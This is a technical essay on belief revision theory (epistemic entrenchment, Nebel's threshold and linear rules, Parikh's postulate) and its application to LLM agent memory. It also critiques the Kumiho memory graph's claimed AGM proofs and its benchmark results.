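The ordering constrains how several choices fit together. If an agent would give up a rather than b, and b rather than r, then by Transitivity it would give up a rather than r. A developer could check this by giving an AI agent three pieces of invented news, starting each time from the same memory. An agent that fails the check has no entrenchment ordering, but one that passes may still be choosing on silly grounds, because any consistent habit counts. Elio and Pelletier mention that Elio's later experiments led to a similar view, on which entrenchment is "not a guide for, but rather a descriptor of" the result.

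Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that the order should come from the agent's reasons. In one of their examples, Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and Smith says that it isn't. Someone who trusts them equally should have no opinion about the rain, while someone who trusts Jones more can go on believing that it is raining. Pollock and Gillies treat an argument as only as strong as the weakest observation or step of reasoning in it, and a belief as only as strong as its strongest undefeated argument.

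An ordering built this way satisfies two of the postulates for entrenchment, provided that nothing defeats the arguments along the way. It satisfies Dominance because deduction never weakens an argument, so a consequence is at least as well justified as the belief that entails it. It satisfies Conjunctiveness because an argument for "p and q" that combines an argument for p with one for q is as strong as the weaker of the two.

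Pollock and Gillies would not regard this as support for the AGM theory, since they think that virtually all its postulates are false. Suppose, for example, that an object looks red and the agent believes that it is red, but then learns that a red light is shining on it. This is no evidence that the object isn't red, since red things also look red in red light, and it contradicts nothing the agent believes. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to go on believing that the object is red, even though it has lost its only reason for believing so.

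### Which beliefs people give up

If entrenchment is a disposition, psychologists can test for it. Elio and Pelletier tested 120 students at the University of Alberta. Each student read a conditional ("if p then q"), a fact and a conclusion that followed from them. They then read a new fact that contradicted the conclusion. The students had to accept the new fact and choose one of three ways to restore consistency. Half of them saw problems made of letters and nonsense syllables. The others read about an alien planet where, for example, any ancient ruin with a force field is inhabited by creatures called Pylons.

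Every student solved a modus ponens problem and a modus tollens problem. In modus ponens problems, students were given "if p then q" and p, concluded q, and then learned not-q. In modus tollens problems, they were given "if p then q" and not-q, concluded not-p, and then learned p. The table gives the percentage who made each choice.

| Choice | Modus ponens, symbols | Modus ponens, stories | Modus tollens, symbols | Modus tollens, stories |
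|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the conditional, reject the fact | 25 | 14 | 33 | 17 |
| Reject the conditional, become unsure of the fact | 38 | 29 | 38 | 54 |
| Reject the conditional, keep the fact | 37 | 58 | 28 | 29 |

Overall, 22% of the choices kept the conditional, compared with the third expected from random picking. People tended to give up the conditional, which is the opposite of what they should do on Gärdenfors's account. This tendency was stronger in the stories, where a conditional reads more like a real regularity. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people treat plain facts as data and conditionals as summaries of data, and give up the summary when it fails.

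Another of their experiments, with 35 students, included a problem with the same structure as the health check. The rule was that if a photography club receives student fees and charges dues, it admits non-students. The club does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. In 82% of cases, the students gave up the rule and kept both facts. The result probably overstates their preference, because the other option was a clumsy list of the ways one or both facts could be false. An agent that followed the majority would keep a and b, give up r, and start by asking whether the process had hung.

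The students' choices don't show that they ranked rules below facts, for two reasons. First, the rules were hardly laws, since the students had only just read them and, as Elio and Pelletier admit, being told to accept a sentence is not the same as believing it. Second, an agent can give up a rule that ranks above the fact it keeps, as the careful team's case showed. Only the opposite choice is conclusive, because someone who rejects just the fact must rank it below the rule. To measure the ranking directly, the experimenters would have had to tell the students only that the rule and the fact were not both true.

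Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief revision and uncertain reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 80 business students in Paris, who could doubt a statement as well as reject it. Of their choices, 78% expressed doubt and 17% were outright rejections. The students again questioned the conditional more often than the fact, and they also questioned the compound statement more often when it was "P or Q" or "not both P and Q". Across all the problems, 53% of choices revised only the compound statement, 25% only the simple one, and 17% both. Politzer and Carles concluded that people question compound statements more because these make more claims that could be wrong.

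Their other experiment undermines any ranking of beliefs by form alone. A group of 19 judges rated everyday conditionals for plausibility, and 36 psychology students then solved modus ponens problems using the most clearly plausible and implausible ones. The students revised the conditional 91% of the time when it was implausible and 44% of the time when it was plausible. So when the conditional was plausible, they revised the fact slightly more often than the conditional. Politzer and Carles did not vary how plausible the facts were, so the experiment does not show how often people would revise a plausible conditional when the fact was doubtful.

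The source of a statement also affects how strongly people hold on to it. In *The effects of source trustworthiness and inference type on human belief revision*, Wolf, Rieger and Knauff (2012) attributed two initial statements, one of them a conditional, to people with different occupations. They then presented a contradicting fact and asked participants which of the two statements they now believed more. Participants' belief in the conditional was significantly lower when it came from someone in a distrusted occupation, such as a used-car salesman, than when it came from a pilot or a firefighter. This effect is close to Pollock and Gillies's example of Jones and Smith, and it does not depend on how much the conditional explains. Wolf, Rieger and Knauff think the result best fits the view that people judge "if p then q" by how probable q is given p.

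Hasson and Johnson-Laird got the opposite result from Elio and Pelletier. They suspected that earlier studies had made the task too easy, because participants always knew that the statements conflicted without having to work it out. They asked 32 Princeton undergraduates to judge whether a new fact was consistent with a conditional and a plain statement, and then to say which of the two they believed more. Seventeen leaned towards the conditional, 9 towards the plain statement, and 6 towards neither. When the same students saw the two statements without a conflicting fact, 19 leaned towards the plain statement and only 4 towards the conditional. Another 32 students also preferred the conditional after a conflict, and the preference was stronger when they had to explain their choice.

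Hasson and Johnson-Laird also raise the possibility that Elio and Pelletier's students rejected the conditional because it always came first, but their own data count against this. In modus ponens problems, their own students favoured whichever statement came first, though only slightly when it was the plain statement.

The change of preference is hard to fit into the formal theory. As Section 2 showed for the health check, an agent that ranks a rule strictly below a fact must give up the rule and keep the fact when it learns that the prediction failed. At least 4 of the 32 students must have leaned towards the plain statement before the conflict and towards the conditional after it. If believability is a measure of entrenchment, these students violated the postulates. They may instead have understood "if" as something stronger than the conditional of classical logic, which is true whenever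 its first half is false, and in that case Section 2's proof does not apply to them.

A thesis from the University of Giessen, *Strategies of human belief revision in deductive reasoning*, reports seven experiments, three of them on the trustworthiness of sources. It found that people used two strategies together. One depends on how they picture the possibilities a statement allows, and the other on how probable they think the statement is. When the strategies favoured different statements, they interfered with each other.

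People may start by trying to explain an inconsistency rather than by comparing the statements. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* cites research by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird in which people tried to explain how an inconsistency arose and revised their beliefs as a side effect. Someone doing this with the failed health check would first look for an explanation, such as a hung process or a moved API, and that explanation would determine whether they gave up r or a.

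## From scores on stored beliefs to an ordering of all sentences

Whatever entrenchment measures, an agent's memory has scores only for the records it stores. The health-check agent has a confidence score for a, b, r and d, but none for c, which it inferred, or for "c or d", which nobody would think to record. Yet the contraction rule compares c with "c or d" to decide whether the colour preference survives.

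An entrenchment ordering ranks far more sentences than the stored beliefs that have scores. Four independent facts give 16 possible worlds and 65,536 logically distinct sentences, all of which the ordering ranks. Ranking the 16 worlds is enough to fix the rest, but the number of worlds doubles with each new fact and passes a billion at thirty facts. An extension rule works out a rank for every sentence from the scores on the stored ones.

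### The threshold rule

Under the threshold rule, a sentence's rank is the highest score t such that the records scoring t or more entail it. If all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, logical truths get rank 1, and sentences that the whole memory does not entail get rank 0.

With the confidence scores, b ranks at 0.9 and a at 0.8. The sentence c follows from a, b and r together but not from a and b alone, so it ranks at 0.6, the score of r. The sentence "c or d" follows from c but not from a and b, so it also ranks at 0.6. The colour preference d ranks at 0.5.

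If the records are consistent, this ranking satisfies all five entrenchment postulates:

- Transitivity holds because the ranks are numbers.
- Dominance holds because any records that entail p also entail whatever p entails.
- Conjunctiveness holds because lowering the threshold only adds records. If p ranks 0.8 and q ranks 0.6, the records scoring 0.6 or more entail both, so they entail "p and q", which therefore ranks 0.6.
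- Minimality holds because every record scores above 0, so the sentences with rank 0 are exactly those that the whole memory does not entail. If the records contradicted each other, they would entail everything and no sentence would have rank 0.
- Maximality holds because no record scores 1, so only sentences that follow from no records at all can rank that high.

Now the check fails. To give up c, the agent compares the rank of c with the rank of "c or x" for each record x, and keeps x only if "c or x" ranks higher. "c or a" ranks 0.8 and "c or b" ranks 0.9, both above c's 0.6, so the agent keeps a and b. "c or r" is equivalent to r, which also ranks 0.6, so the agent drops r. The result is a definite diagnosis that the port and the firewall are fine and something else stopped the check.

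But "c or d" also ranks 0.6, so the agent forgets that the user likes cool colours. This loss is usually called drowning. The preference has nothing to do with the port, and the agent drops it only because it scored below the record at fault.

Grove's spheres show why this happens. Under the threshold rule, a world's distance from the centre is the score of the highest-scoring record that is false in it. The nearest worlds where the check fails are at distance 0.6 because r is false in them. Making d false as well does not increase the distance, so worlds where the user also prefers warm colours are just as near.

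Drowning gets worse as the mistaken record's score rises. Suppose an engineer reports that the firewall blocks port 8080. This contradicts b, which ranks 0.9, and since none of the other three records ranks higher, the agent discards all four. It can still infer r, because r is true whenever b is false, but it no longer has any beliefs about where the API listens or which colours the user likes.

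Nebel (1994), in *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, proved that an agent can use this rule without computing the full ordering. The agent finds the lowest score such that the records with that score or higher are consistent with the news, discards all records with lower scores, and adds the news. The resulting beliefs are the same as those the full entrenchment ordering would produce. Nebel called this method cut base revision and conceded that it seems "too radical in deleting beliefs".

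The rationale is that the threshold rule treats the scores as lower bounds and gives every sentence the lowest rank they allow. The four scores don't force "c or d" above 0.6, and they don't show whether c and d are unrelated. If c and d are unrelated, "c or d" can be false only when two separate things have gone wrong, which should be harder to believe than one. Drowning would be more reasonable if every record scoring 0.6 or less came from the same old setup guide, since an error in one would then cast doubt on the others.

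### When scores clash with logic

Suppose the agent had also stored c as a record, and the model had given it a confidence of 0.3. No entrenchment ordering can agree with that score, because a, b and r entail c and all of them score 0.6 or more. Rott found that some entrenchment ordering ranks the records in the same order as their scores if and only if, whenever some records entail another, at least one of them scores no higher than the record they entail.

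Mary-Anne Williams's *On the logic of theory base change* (1994) uses a nearly identical idea. Williams calls a ranking of stored beliefs an ensconcement if the beliefs ranked strictly above a given belief never entail it, unless it is a logical truth, and if only logical truths rank at the very top. An ensconcement is in effect a short description of a full entrenchment ordering, which the threshold rule can generate from it. Williams also showed that revising two belief bases with equivalent ensconcements leads to the same consequences, so on this approach the wording of the stored beliefs matters less than it might seem. Williams's *Iterated Theory Base Change* (1995) uses rankings of stored sentences in a computational model for making successive changes.

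Scores that a model assigns one record at a time won't necessarily satisfy these conditions, and checking them means working out which records entail which. Nebel showed that the agent can skip the check, because the threshold rule produces an entrenchment ordering from any scores. The rule also corrects scores that clash. It raises c from 0.3 to 0.6, and the revisions are the same as if c had scored 0.6 from the start.

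### The linear rule

An agent that wants to keep d can use the linear rule. It goes through its records from the highest score to the lowest, keeping each one unless that record and those already kept would together entail the belief it is giving up. For the failed check, the agent keeps b and then a. It skips r, because a, b and r together entail c, and keeps d, which does not help to derive c. If the engineer instead reports that the firewall blocks the port, the agent drops b and keeps a, r and d.

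The order of the scores determines which premise the agent gives up. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, gives an example with the same structure as the health check. A suspect with no tan claims to have gone swimming at the beach. You saw that the sun was shining, and you firmly believe that anyone who swims at the beach in the sun gets a tan. The rule about tanning ranks highest and the suspect's claim lowest, so you keep the rule and what you saw, and conclude that the suspect lied. In the health check, r ranks below both facts, so the agent gives up r.

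The linear rule also corresponds to an entrenchment ordering, which can be constructed by giving each record a penalty. The lowest-scoring record gets a penalty of 1, and the penalty doubles for each record above it, so d has 1, r has 2, a has 4 and b has 8. A world's distance is the total penalty of the records that are false in it. Because the penalties double, each record's penalty is larger than the sum of those below it, so a higher record takes priority over all lower ones, as it does when the agent works down the list. The table compares the two orderings.

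| Sentence | Rank under the threshold rule | Rank under the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.9 | 8 |
| a | 0.8 | 4 |
| c or d | 0.6 | 3 |
| c | 0.6 | 2 |
| r | 0.6 | 2 |
| d | 0.5 | 1 |

The numbers on the two scales can't be compared directly, but the orderings can. Both rules put the four records in the same order. They differ on "c or d", which ties with c under the threshold rule but ranks above c under the linear rule, so d survives only under the linear rule.

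Nebel proved that the threshold rule can always reproduce the linear rule's results if the agent adds every disjunction of its records and ranks each one by the sum of its members' penalties. "r or d" then has rank 3, just above r. When the check fails, the threshold rule keeps b, a and "r or d". Together with the news, a and b imply that r is false, so d must be true, and the agent gets the preference back. But this turns four records into fifteen, and forty into more than a trillion. Nebel argued that a much smaller translation is unlikely to exist, so the same list of scores carries far more information under the linear rule.

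A weakness of the linear rule is that its results can depend on which conclusions the agent has written down. Suppose the agent stores its conclusion c with a score of 0.6, the rank c already had. When the engineer reports that the firewall blocks the port, the agent drops b and keeps a, as before. It also keeps c, because nothing left contradicts it, so it still believes that the health check succeeds even though it has lost a premise needed to derive this. If it had not written c down, it would have had no opinion on whether the health check succeeds. Nebel (1996), in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, compared several rules on this kind of sensitivity and found the threshold rule the least sensitive. Writing down a conclusion at the rank it already has never changes that rule's results. In this case, though, the threshold rule avoids the stale conclusion by discarding every other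 record as well.

### Ties and the cost of revising

The linear rule needs a strict order, but real scores tie, since in-degrees are small whole numbers and two records can easily have the same confidence. The agent could treat tied records as a single record and drop them together, but that brings back drowning on a small scale. If a, r and d all scored 0.6, the agent would lose d along with a and r.

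Nebel's prioritised base revision avoids this. The agent takes the records with the highest score and keeps as many as it can without bringing back the belief it is giving up, then repeats this for each lower score. If there is more than one way to do this, it believes only what they all have in common. With the three-way tie, it can keep either a and d or r and d. Either way it believes b and d, but it has no opinion about where the API listens.

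Prioritised base revision satisfies the six basic AGM postulates for revision and Superexpansion, but Subexpansion can fail when scores tie, as an example adapted from Nebel's 1992 paper shows. You hold three equally ranked rules: parents are married, people who live alone are unmarried, and anyone who wears a ring is either married or a dandy. You then meet someone who is a parent, lives alone and wears a ring. If you give up the rule about living alone, they are married. If you give up the rule about parents, they are unmarried, so the ring rule implies that they are a dandy. In both cases, it follows that they are married or a dandy.

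You then learn that they are not a dandy. This is consistent with what you believe, so Subexpansion requires you to conclude that they are married. But if you start again from the three rules with all the facts at once, you can also resolve the conflict by keeping only the rule about living alone, which implies that they are unmarried. Because the possible resolutions disagree, you end up with no opinion on whether they are married.

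The problem disappears when there are no ties. Nebel showed that the linear rule then satisfies all eight AGM postulates, and so does the threshold rule. He also proved that, for languages with finitely many basic facts, each rule can produce every revision that satisfies the postulates, given suitable records and scores. The postulates therefore give no reason to prefer one rule to the other, and an agent can satisfy all of them and still forget which colours its user likes.

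The rules differ more in what they cost. To revise, an agent has to check whether sets of sentences are consistent, and for propositional logic this problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case. No extension rule escapes this, but some need many more checks than others:

| Rule | Revision postulates | Checks for n records | If all sentences are Horn clauses |
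|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All eight | About log n | Fast: at most about n log n steps |
| Linear | All eight | At most n | Fast: at most about n² steps |
| Prioritised, with ties | Seven, but Subexpansion can fail | No known method with a manageable number | Still coNP-complete |

Horn clauses are a restricted kind of sentence covering plain facts and rules like r, which have several conditions and a single conclusion. For Horn clauses, n is the total length of the sentences. For a thousand records with different scores, the threshold rule needs about ten consistency checks, because the agent can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. The linear rule needs up to a thousand. An agent whose records are in plain English would probably have to ask a language model to make each check, so the number of checks would affect accuracy as well as speed.

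Ties make the problem harder because the agent has to consider combinations of records, and two records per score are enough to put it in the harder class. Suppose a memory contains twenty pairs of equally ranked facts, and the agent learns that exactly one fact in each pair is true. It then has more than a million equally good ways to restore consistency. In this case the agent could just store what it learned, but Marco Cadoli and colleagues showed that in general there is probably no compact way to write down the result.

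One remedy is to store only the records that survive in every combination, a policy Marianne Winslett called "when in doubt, throw it out". This keeps the memory small, but Nebel found that it does not reduce computation in the worst case, and it can violate both supplementary postulates.

### Leaving unrelated beliefs alone

In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a postulate that directly rules out drowning. Suppose an agent's belief set consists of the consequences of two sentences that have no vocabulary in common, and the news uses only the vocabulary of one of them. Then the agent's beliefs outside that vocabulary should not change. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Epistemic-entrenchment Characterization of Parikh's Axiom*, give the example that someone revising their beliefs about quantum mechanics is unlikely to revise their beliefs about the Greek economy. The eight AGM postulates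 do not guarantee Parikh's postulate, but earlier work by Peppas and others showed that they are compatible with it.

Aravanis and colleagues worked out what the postulate requires of an entrenchment ordering. They divide the belief set into units, which are sentences with no vocabulary in common that together entail everything else the agent believes, and identify which units support each belief. A belief q is better supported than p if removing enough units to leave q without support always removes more than was needed to leave p without support. If the agent has an opinion on every question its language can express, the postulate requires better-supported beliefs to be strictly more entrenched.

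This condition gives the right answer for c and "c or d". Removing the unit c leaves c without support, but d still supports "c or d", so the agent would have to remove both units to give it up. The condition therefore requires "c or d" to rank above c, which preserves the preference. The threshold rule violates the condition because it lets the two sentences tie.

When the agent has no opinion on some questions, the condition applies only to pairs of beliefs that follow from the same sentences in the vocabulary of p's supporting units. If two such beliefs have the same support, they must rank equally.

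But the postulate also determines how the agent must explain the failed check. If a, b, c and d are four separate facts, then a, b, r and d together have the same consequences as a, b, c and d, so the units of the belief set are a, b, c and d. The news that the check failed concerns only c, so the postulate protects a, b and d, and the agent must give up r whatever the scores are. The agent could never conclude from a failed check that someone had moved the API, so the careless team's ordering, which seemed sensible, would be irrational.

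This happens because a belief set doesn't show how the agent arrived at c. The agent can avoid the problem by applying Parikh's idea to its records rather than to its belief set. The records a, b and r belong together because r mentions the other two, while d shares no vocabulary with any of them. This version protects d and leaves the other three open to revision. The linear rule always respects this version if the records are consistent, because the agent skips only records that would help to bring back the rejected belief, and an unrelated record never does.

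### The same scores, different revisions

An agent's scores alone therefore do not determine how it will revise its beliefs. Given the same four confidences and the same failed check, the agent keeps a and b under the threshold rule, but a, b and d under the linear rule. The scores and an extension rule, including a way to handle ties, together determine the result. Belief revision software can make the choice of rule explicit. The engine described in *SATEN* takes a single ranking from the user and offers several rules for applying it.

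Both rules also assume that if a scores below r, and r below b, the agent should give up a when the check fails. The scores do not justify this. The careful team's ordering also ranks a below r, but there the agent keeps a because "a or c" ranks above both a and r. Neither rule can recover the rank of "a or c" from the scores on a, b, r and d. But if the agent stores "a or c" as a record with a higher score than r, both rules give the careful team's answer.

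## A memory graph that leaves the ordering open

Kumiho, the memory system that supplied the port number and colour preference for the health check example, stores dates, dependency links and model-assigned scores, but has no rule for ordering beliefs by them. In the paper describing it, Park maps AGM theory onto a graph database and concedes that the missing ordering leaves part of the theory unproved. The paper is therefore a test of how far a working memory system can get without an ordering.

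### Versions, tags and edges

Each unit of memory in Kumiho is an item, such as "favourite colour". An item holds a series of snapshots that never change once stored. Park calls the snapshots "revisions", but this section uses "versions" because revision is also an AGM operation. Tags are named pointers, such as "current", that the system can move from one version to another. The belief base is the contents of all tagged versions.

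To revise a belief, the agent writes a new version, links it to the old one with a "supersedes" edge and moves the tag to the new version. In one real case, a user said on 5 February that their favourite colour was blue, and on 7 February that it was black. The "blue" version lost its tag and therefore left the belief base, but it stayed in the graph, where an auditor can still see what the agent believed on 6 February.

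"Depends on" edges link a conclusion to the records that support it. After changing the colour, the agent can list everything that depended on it, such as a plan for decorating a room, and decide what to do about each. The edges themselves never add or remove a belief.

To contract by a belief, Kumiho removes the tags from every tagged version whose content includes that belief. It can also mark a whole item as deprecated, which hides it from normal searches. Park describes this as Kumiho's selection function, but it untags every match and has no priorities for selecting among them.

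### What Park claims to prove

Park claims to satisfy five of the six basic postulates for revision: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. The sixth, Closure, does not apply to belief bases. Park also claims to satisfy two postulates for contraction from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Relevance and Core-Retainment, and deliberately rejects Recovery.

Under Core-Retainment, an agent may drop q to give up p only if some set of its stored beliefs does not imply p but would imply it with q added. Relevance also requires that set to include every belief that survives the contraction. Park states both postulates without this extra requirement.

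Park wrote 49 scenarios to test the implementation. Each one starts with an empty graph, carries out revisions or contractions, and compares the result with a postulate. Some are meant to be difficult, such as ten updates in a row to the same item. Kumiho passed all 49. Schefren reports that *Atlas*, an open-source system built on Kumiho's design, also passed 49 scenarios, including seven for Relevance and nine for Core-Retainment.

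Park argues that the two supplementary postulates also hold, but does not claim to have proved them. A proof would need an entrenchment ordering or something equivalent, and Park writes: "We do not construct this ordering." Park suggests that the "supersedes" edges provide a natural ordering, but they rank only successive versions of the same item, so they cannot compare a belief about a port with one about a firewall.

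Park believes no earlier work had connected AGM theory with agent memory. The connection is still not widely known. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit held eight months later, states that belief revision has "not yet been connected to LLM agents".

Park also ran Kumiho on two memory benchmarks. LoCoMo asks 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. Kumiho scored 0.447 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the highest of the systems Park compares, and it refused to answer 97.5% of the questions designed to make it invent an answer. In LoCoMo-Plus, the agent has to connect a remark with something a speaker said weeks or months earlier in different words. Kumiho scored 93.3%, against 45.7% for the best other system. When the benchmark's creators ran Kumiho, it scored in the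 mid-80s.

Neither benchmark tests revision. Park points out that LoCoMo's questions never require the system to detect a contradiction or replace a belief. In one LoCoMo-Plus item, a speaker gives up sugar and later mentions indulging in new desserts, but to answer well the system only has to notice the conflict with the stored belief. Park credits the refusals to the belief revision design, because the graph contains nothing invented. But a memory that never revised anything would also contain only what people had said. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, found that 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key is wrong.

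The missing test, as Park says, is one whose questions an agent can answer only if it has revised its beliefs correctly.

### Unrelated facts in the same version

A version can hold several beliefs. For example, a summary of a conversation might record both that the API listens on port 8080 and that the user prefers cool colours. If the agent gives up the belief about the port, the system untags the whole version, so the agent drops the colour preference too.

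Core-Retainment forbids this. Kumiho's logic treats every stored fact as an atom, a sentence with no logical connection to any other. A set of atoms implies the port number only if it contains the port number, so adding a colour preference to a set never causes it to imply the port number. Relevance is stricter, so the contraction violates it too.

In the proof of Relevance, Park admits that adding the second belief back "does not by itself restore" the first. Park then argues that the removal still counts as relevant, since the agent dropped the second belief only because it was in the same version as the first. But which facts share a version depends on how the agent took its notes, and the postulates are meant to prevent this kind of loss.

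Park uses the same kind of case to show why Recovery fails. A version holds three beliefs, the agent gives up one and then adds it back, and the other two do not return. Park also allows storing one belief per item. If every version held a single fact, giving up a fact would remove nothing else, so Relevance would hold. But adding the fact back would restore the original base, so Recovery would hold too. When an agent gives up a single fact, Kumiho therefore satisfies both postulates or violates both, depending on how the agent has stored its beliefs, whereas Park claims that it satisfies Relevance and violates Recovery.

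The 49 tests did not reveal the problem. A scenario that stored two unrelated facts in one version, gave up one and applied the definition would fail. Either no scenario does this, or the tests check something weaker than the definition. Even so, *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from experience, cites Kumiho as showing that these guarantees are feasible.

### Conclusions that no record contains

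Kumiho removes too little when several records jointly imply a belief. In the health check example, c follows from a, b and r together, but none of the three contains it. If the agent gives up c, Kumiho untags any record of c but leaves a, b and r alone, so c still follows. This violates the Success postulate for contraction. Park's list of proved postulates includes Success for revision but not for contraction.

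Park describes this as a deliberate choice, because Kumiho works with a belief base and finding everything the stored beliefs imply would take a lot of computation. But an agent that contracts a belief base still has to be able to remove beliefs that the base implies, as well as those it contains. The computation is also manageable for records like these, because they are Horn clauses.

When the check fails, Kumiho's agent records the failure and keeps a, b and r. If r counted as a conditional, the base would be inconsistent, and the Consistency postulate would fail. Kumiho avoids this only because it stores r as text, which the logic treats as another atom. The base is therefore formally consistent, although the four records, read for their meaning, cannot all be true.

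### When two port numbers contradict each other

Treating facts as atoms also causes trouble with ordinary updates. Suppose the agent believes that the API listens on port 8080, then learns that it listens on port 9090. These two facts are different atoms, and Park's proof of Consistency relies on different atoms never contradicting each other. Even a memory that never removed anything would therefore satisfy the postulate.

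But Vacuity requires the agent to keep all its beliefs if the news is consistent with them. The new port is consistent with every atom in the base, so the agent should keep its belief in port 8080 too. Kumiho instead moves the tag and drops that belief. The change from blue to black violates Vacuity in the same way. Park says that Vacuity does not apply in that case because the new colour contradicts the old one, but the proof of Consistency rules out such a contradiction.

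Kumiho lacks a rule that each slot, such as the API's port, has only one value. With that rule, the two port numbers contradict each other, and dropping the old one is correct. Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things that Kumiho's logic cannot express, and warns that stronger logics could run into a known impossibility result for description logics, which many ontologies use. But this rule does not need a stronger logic. Kumiho's language includes "not" and "and", so it can already express "not both 8080 and 9090". The agent would need one such sentence for each pair of conflicting values, and the only obstacle is that Park allows only atoms in the belief base.

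Other systems make the rule explicit. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping periods of validity. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that keeps one current value per key and replaces it when a new one arrives. Filtering the agent's retrievals with this record cut the rate of stale results on questions about updated facts from 19.4% to 10.9%. This result is better evidence for movable tags than either of Park's benchmarks.

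Kumiho doesn't follow the rule consistently, for two reasons. First, its belief base includes versions with any tag, not just "current". In one of Park's examples, the first version of a design decision keeps the tag "initial" after a third version has become current, so both count as the agent's beliefs. Second, Kumiho's search leaves out deprecated items but not older versions of active ones. After the user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, a search for it returned both versions and scored blue higher, at 4.70 against 3.27. The agent gets the right answer only because its instructions tell it to prefer the newest memory when two conflict.

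### Where an ordering has work to do

The ordering matters only when the agent has a choice about what to give up. Whether it does depends on what its memory contains:

| The memory contains | News | Smallest changes that restore consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts only | The API listens on 9090 | None needed |
| Facts and a one-value rule that is beyond doubt | The API listens on 9090 | Drop port 8080 |
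| Facts and a one-value rule that could be wrong | The API listens on 9090 | Drop port 8080, or drop the rule |
| Facts and the conditional r | The check failed | Drop a, b or r |

In the second case, the linear rule gives the same result for any strict ranking with the one-value rules at the top. It keeps those rules, drops the old port number and keeps everything else. Since the linear rule satisfies all eight postulates, Park could fill the gap in the proof with an arbitrary ordering if each version held one fact and the one-value rules were fixed. The choice of ordering would affect only updates more complicated than these, such as news that either the port or the firewall setting has changed.

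The third case arises because one-value rules are often false. A server, for example, can listen on two ports. Wang's main example of a contradiction is a patient whose medication is penicillin in one record and amoxicillin in a later one, but patients can take more than one drug at a time. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn against a single "newest wins" rule for this reason. A new fact may replace one that used to be true, correct one that was always wrong, or be true alongside the old fact in a different context. If both are true, the agent should give up the one-value rule.

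Many systems use a language model to settle such conflicts. Wang points out that the model may choose differently if it judges the same contradiction again. In that case, its choices do not follow any fixed ordering.

For choices like these, Park suggests three possible sources of an ordering and has a doubt about each:

- Recency makes newer beliefs harder to give up, but overvalues them regardless of the evidence.
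- Structural centrality favours beliefs with a high in-degree among the "depends on" edges, but overvalues well-connected beliefs even if the connections are weak.
- Confidence scores come from a language model that reviews the memory in the background, so they are only as good as its judgement. The model is also asked how useful a memory will be, not how likely it is to be true.

Park conjectures that different types of belief need different orderings. The deployed system already has a rudimentary ordering. By default, its background review cannot deprecate items tagged "published", which means a person or an approval process has checked them. When other memories conflict, the agent's instructions amount to preferring the most recent one.

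## Recency

Kumiho's agent prefers the newest memory when two conflict. Ordering beliefs by recency is cheap, since almost every record already has a date.

In the health check example, the agent recorded the port number a on day 1, the colour preference d on day 4, the firewall setting b on day 6 and the rule r on day 9. When the check fails, an agent using the linear rule works back from the newest record, keeping r, b and d and giving up a. The threshold rule gives the same result, though d survives only because the agent recorded it after a. Either way, the agent concludes that the API is not on port 8080 and sends an engineer to find the new port.

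Giving up the port number is right if somebody has moved the API since day 1, but not if the process has hung. The port number ranks lowest only because the agent learned it first, and people setting up a service usually note where it is before they note how it behaves. An agent that learned things in that order will tend to give up facts and keep rules, which is the opposite of what most of Elio and Pelletier's students did.

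### Three kinds of date

A date can record when a fact became true, when the evidence reached the agent, or when the system wrote the record. Suppose an API moves from port 8080 to port 9090 on day 12, and the agent reads the new configuration on day 14. On day 20 the user uploads a log from day 3, which shows the API on 8080. If the agent orders its evidence by arrival, it goes back to believing the port is 8080, but if it orders the evidence by the day each item describes, it keeps 9090.

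The date on which a belief was written can make its evidence look newer or older than it is. An overnight job that merges old notes into a tidier one gives the result a new date, although nobody has learned anything. If an agent checks the port on day 8, finds it unchanged and writes nothing, belief a keeps its day 1 date. Under a recency ordering, a would then be the first belief given up, although it is the best tested of the three.

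### Changes and corrections

Preferring the newest report makes sense when the world has changed. If a user's favourite colour was blue on 5 February and black on 7 February, the user told the truth both times and the older report is out of date, so the agent doesn't need to judge which is more reliable. But if two people give different birthplaces for the same user, at least one of them is wrong, and the order in which they spoke is no evidence of which.

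Theorists distinguish update, which is learning that the world has changed, from revision, which is learning more about a world that has stayed the same. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the standard account of the difference in the early 1990s. In a version of their best-known example, an agent knows that exactly one of two servers, A and B, is running. If a monitor reports that A is running, the agent should conclude that B is not. If the agent learns that somebody has started A, it should not draw that conclusion. It should instead work out what starting A would do in each situation it thought possible. If A was already running, B is still off, and if B was running, both are on now. Both messages may arrive at the same moment and produce the same record, "A is running", so the agent cannot use the date to decide whether to revise or update.

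Recency can fail even when a fact simply changes. Suppose that on day 0, before storing either port number, the agent stored the rule that the API has a single port. When it learns that the API listens on 9090, both the threshold rule and the linear rule keep the record of 8080 and give up the older one-port rule. The agent now believes that the API listens on both ports. Real systems avoid this by overwriting the value in a slot, which in effect exempts the one-value rule from the ordering. So newest-first works on changing facts because a designer has already decided which attributes can have only one value.

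### Dates against logic

Ordering beliefs by their raw dates also violates Dominance. Suppose the agent recorded on day 0 that the API listens on a port above 1024, and on day 1 that it listens on port 8080. The second sentence entails the first, so "above 1024" must be at least as entrenched, but ordering by date makes it less entrenched because it is older. An agent that followed the dates would try to give up "above 1024" while keeping 8080, and would fail because "above 1024" still follows from 8080.

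The threshold rule fixes this by raising "above 1024" to day 1. This is sensible because a report that the port is 8080 is also a report that it is above 1024, so the agent's evidence for the weaker sentence was more recent than the date assigned to it.

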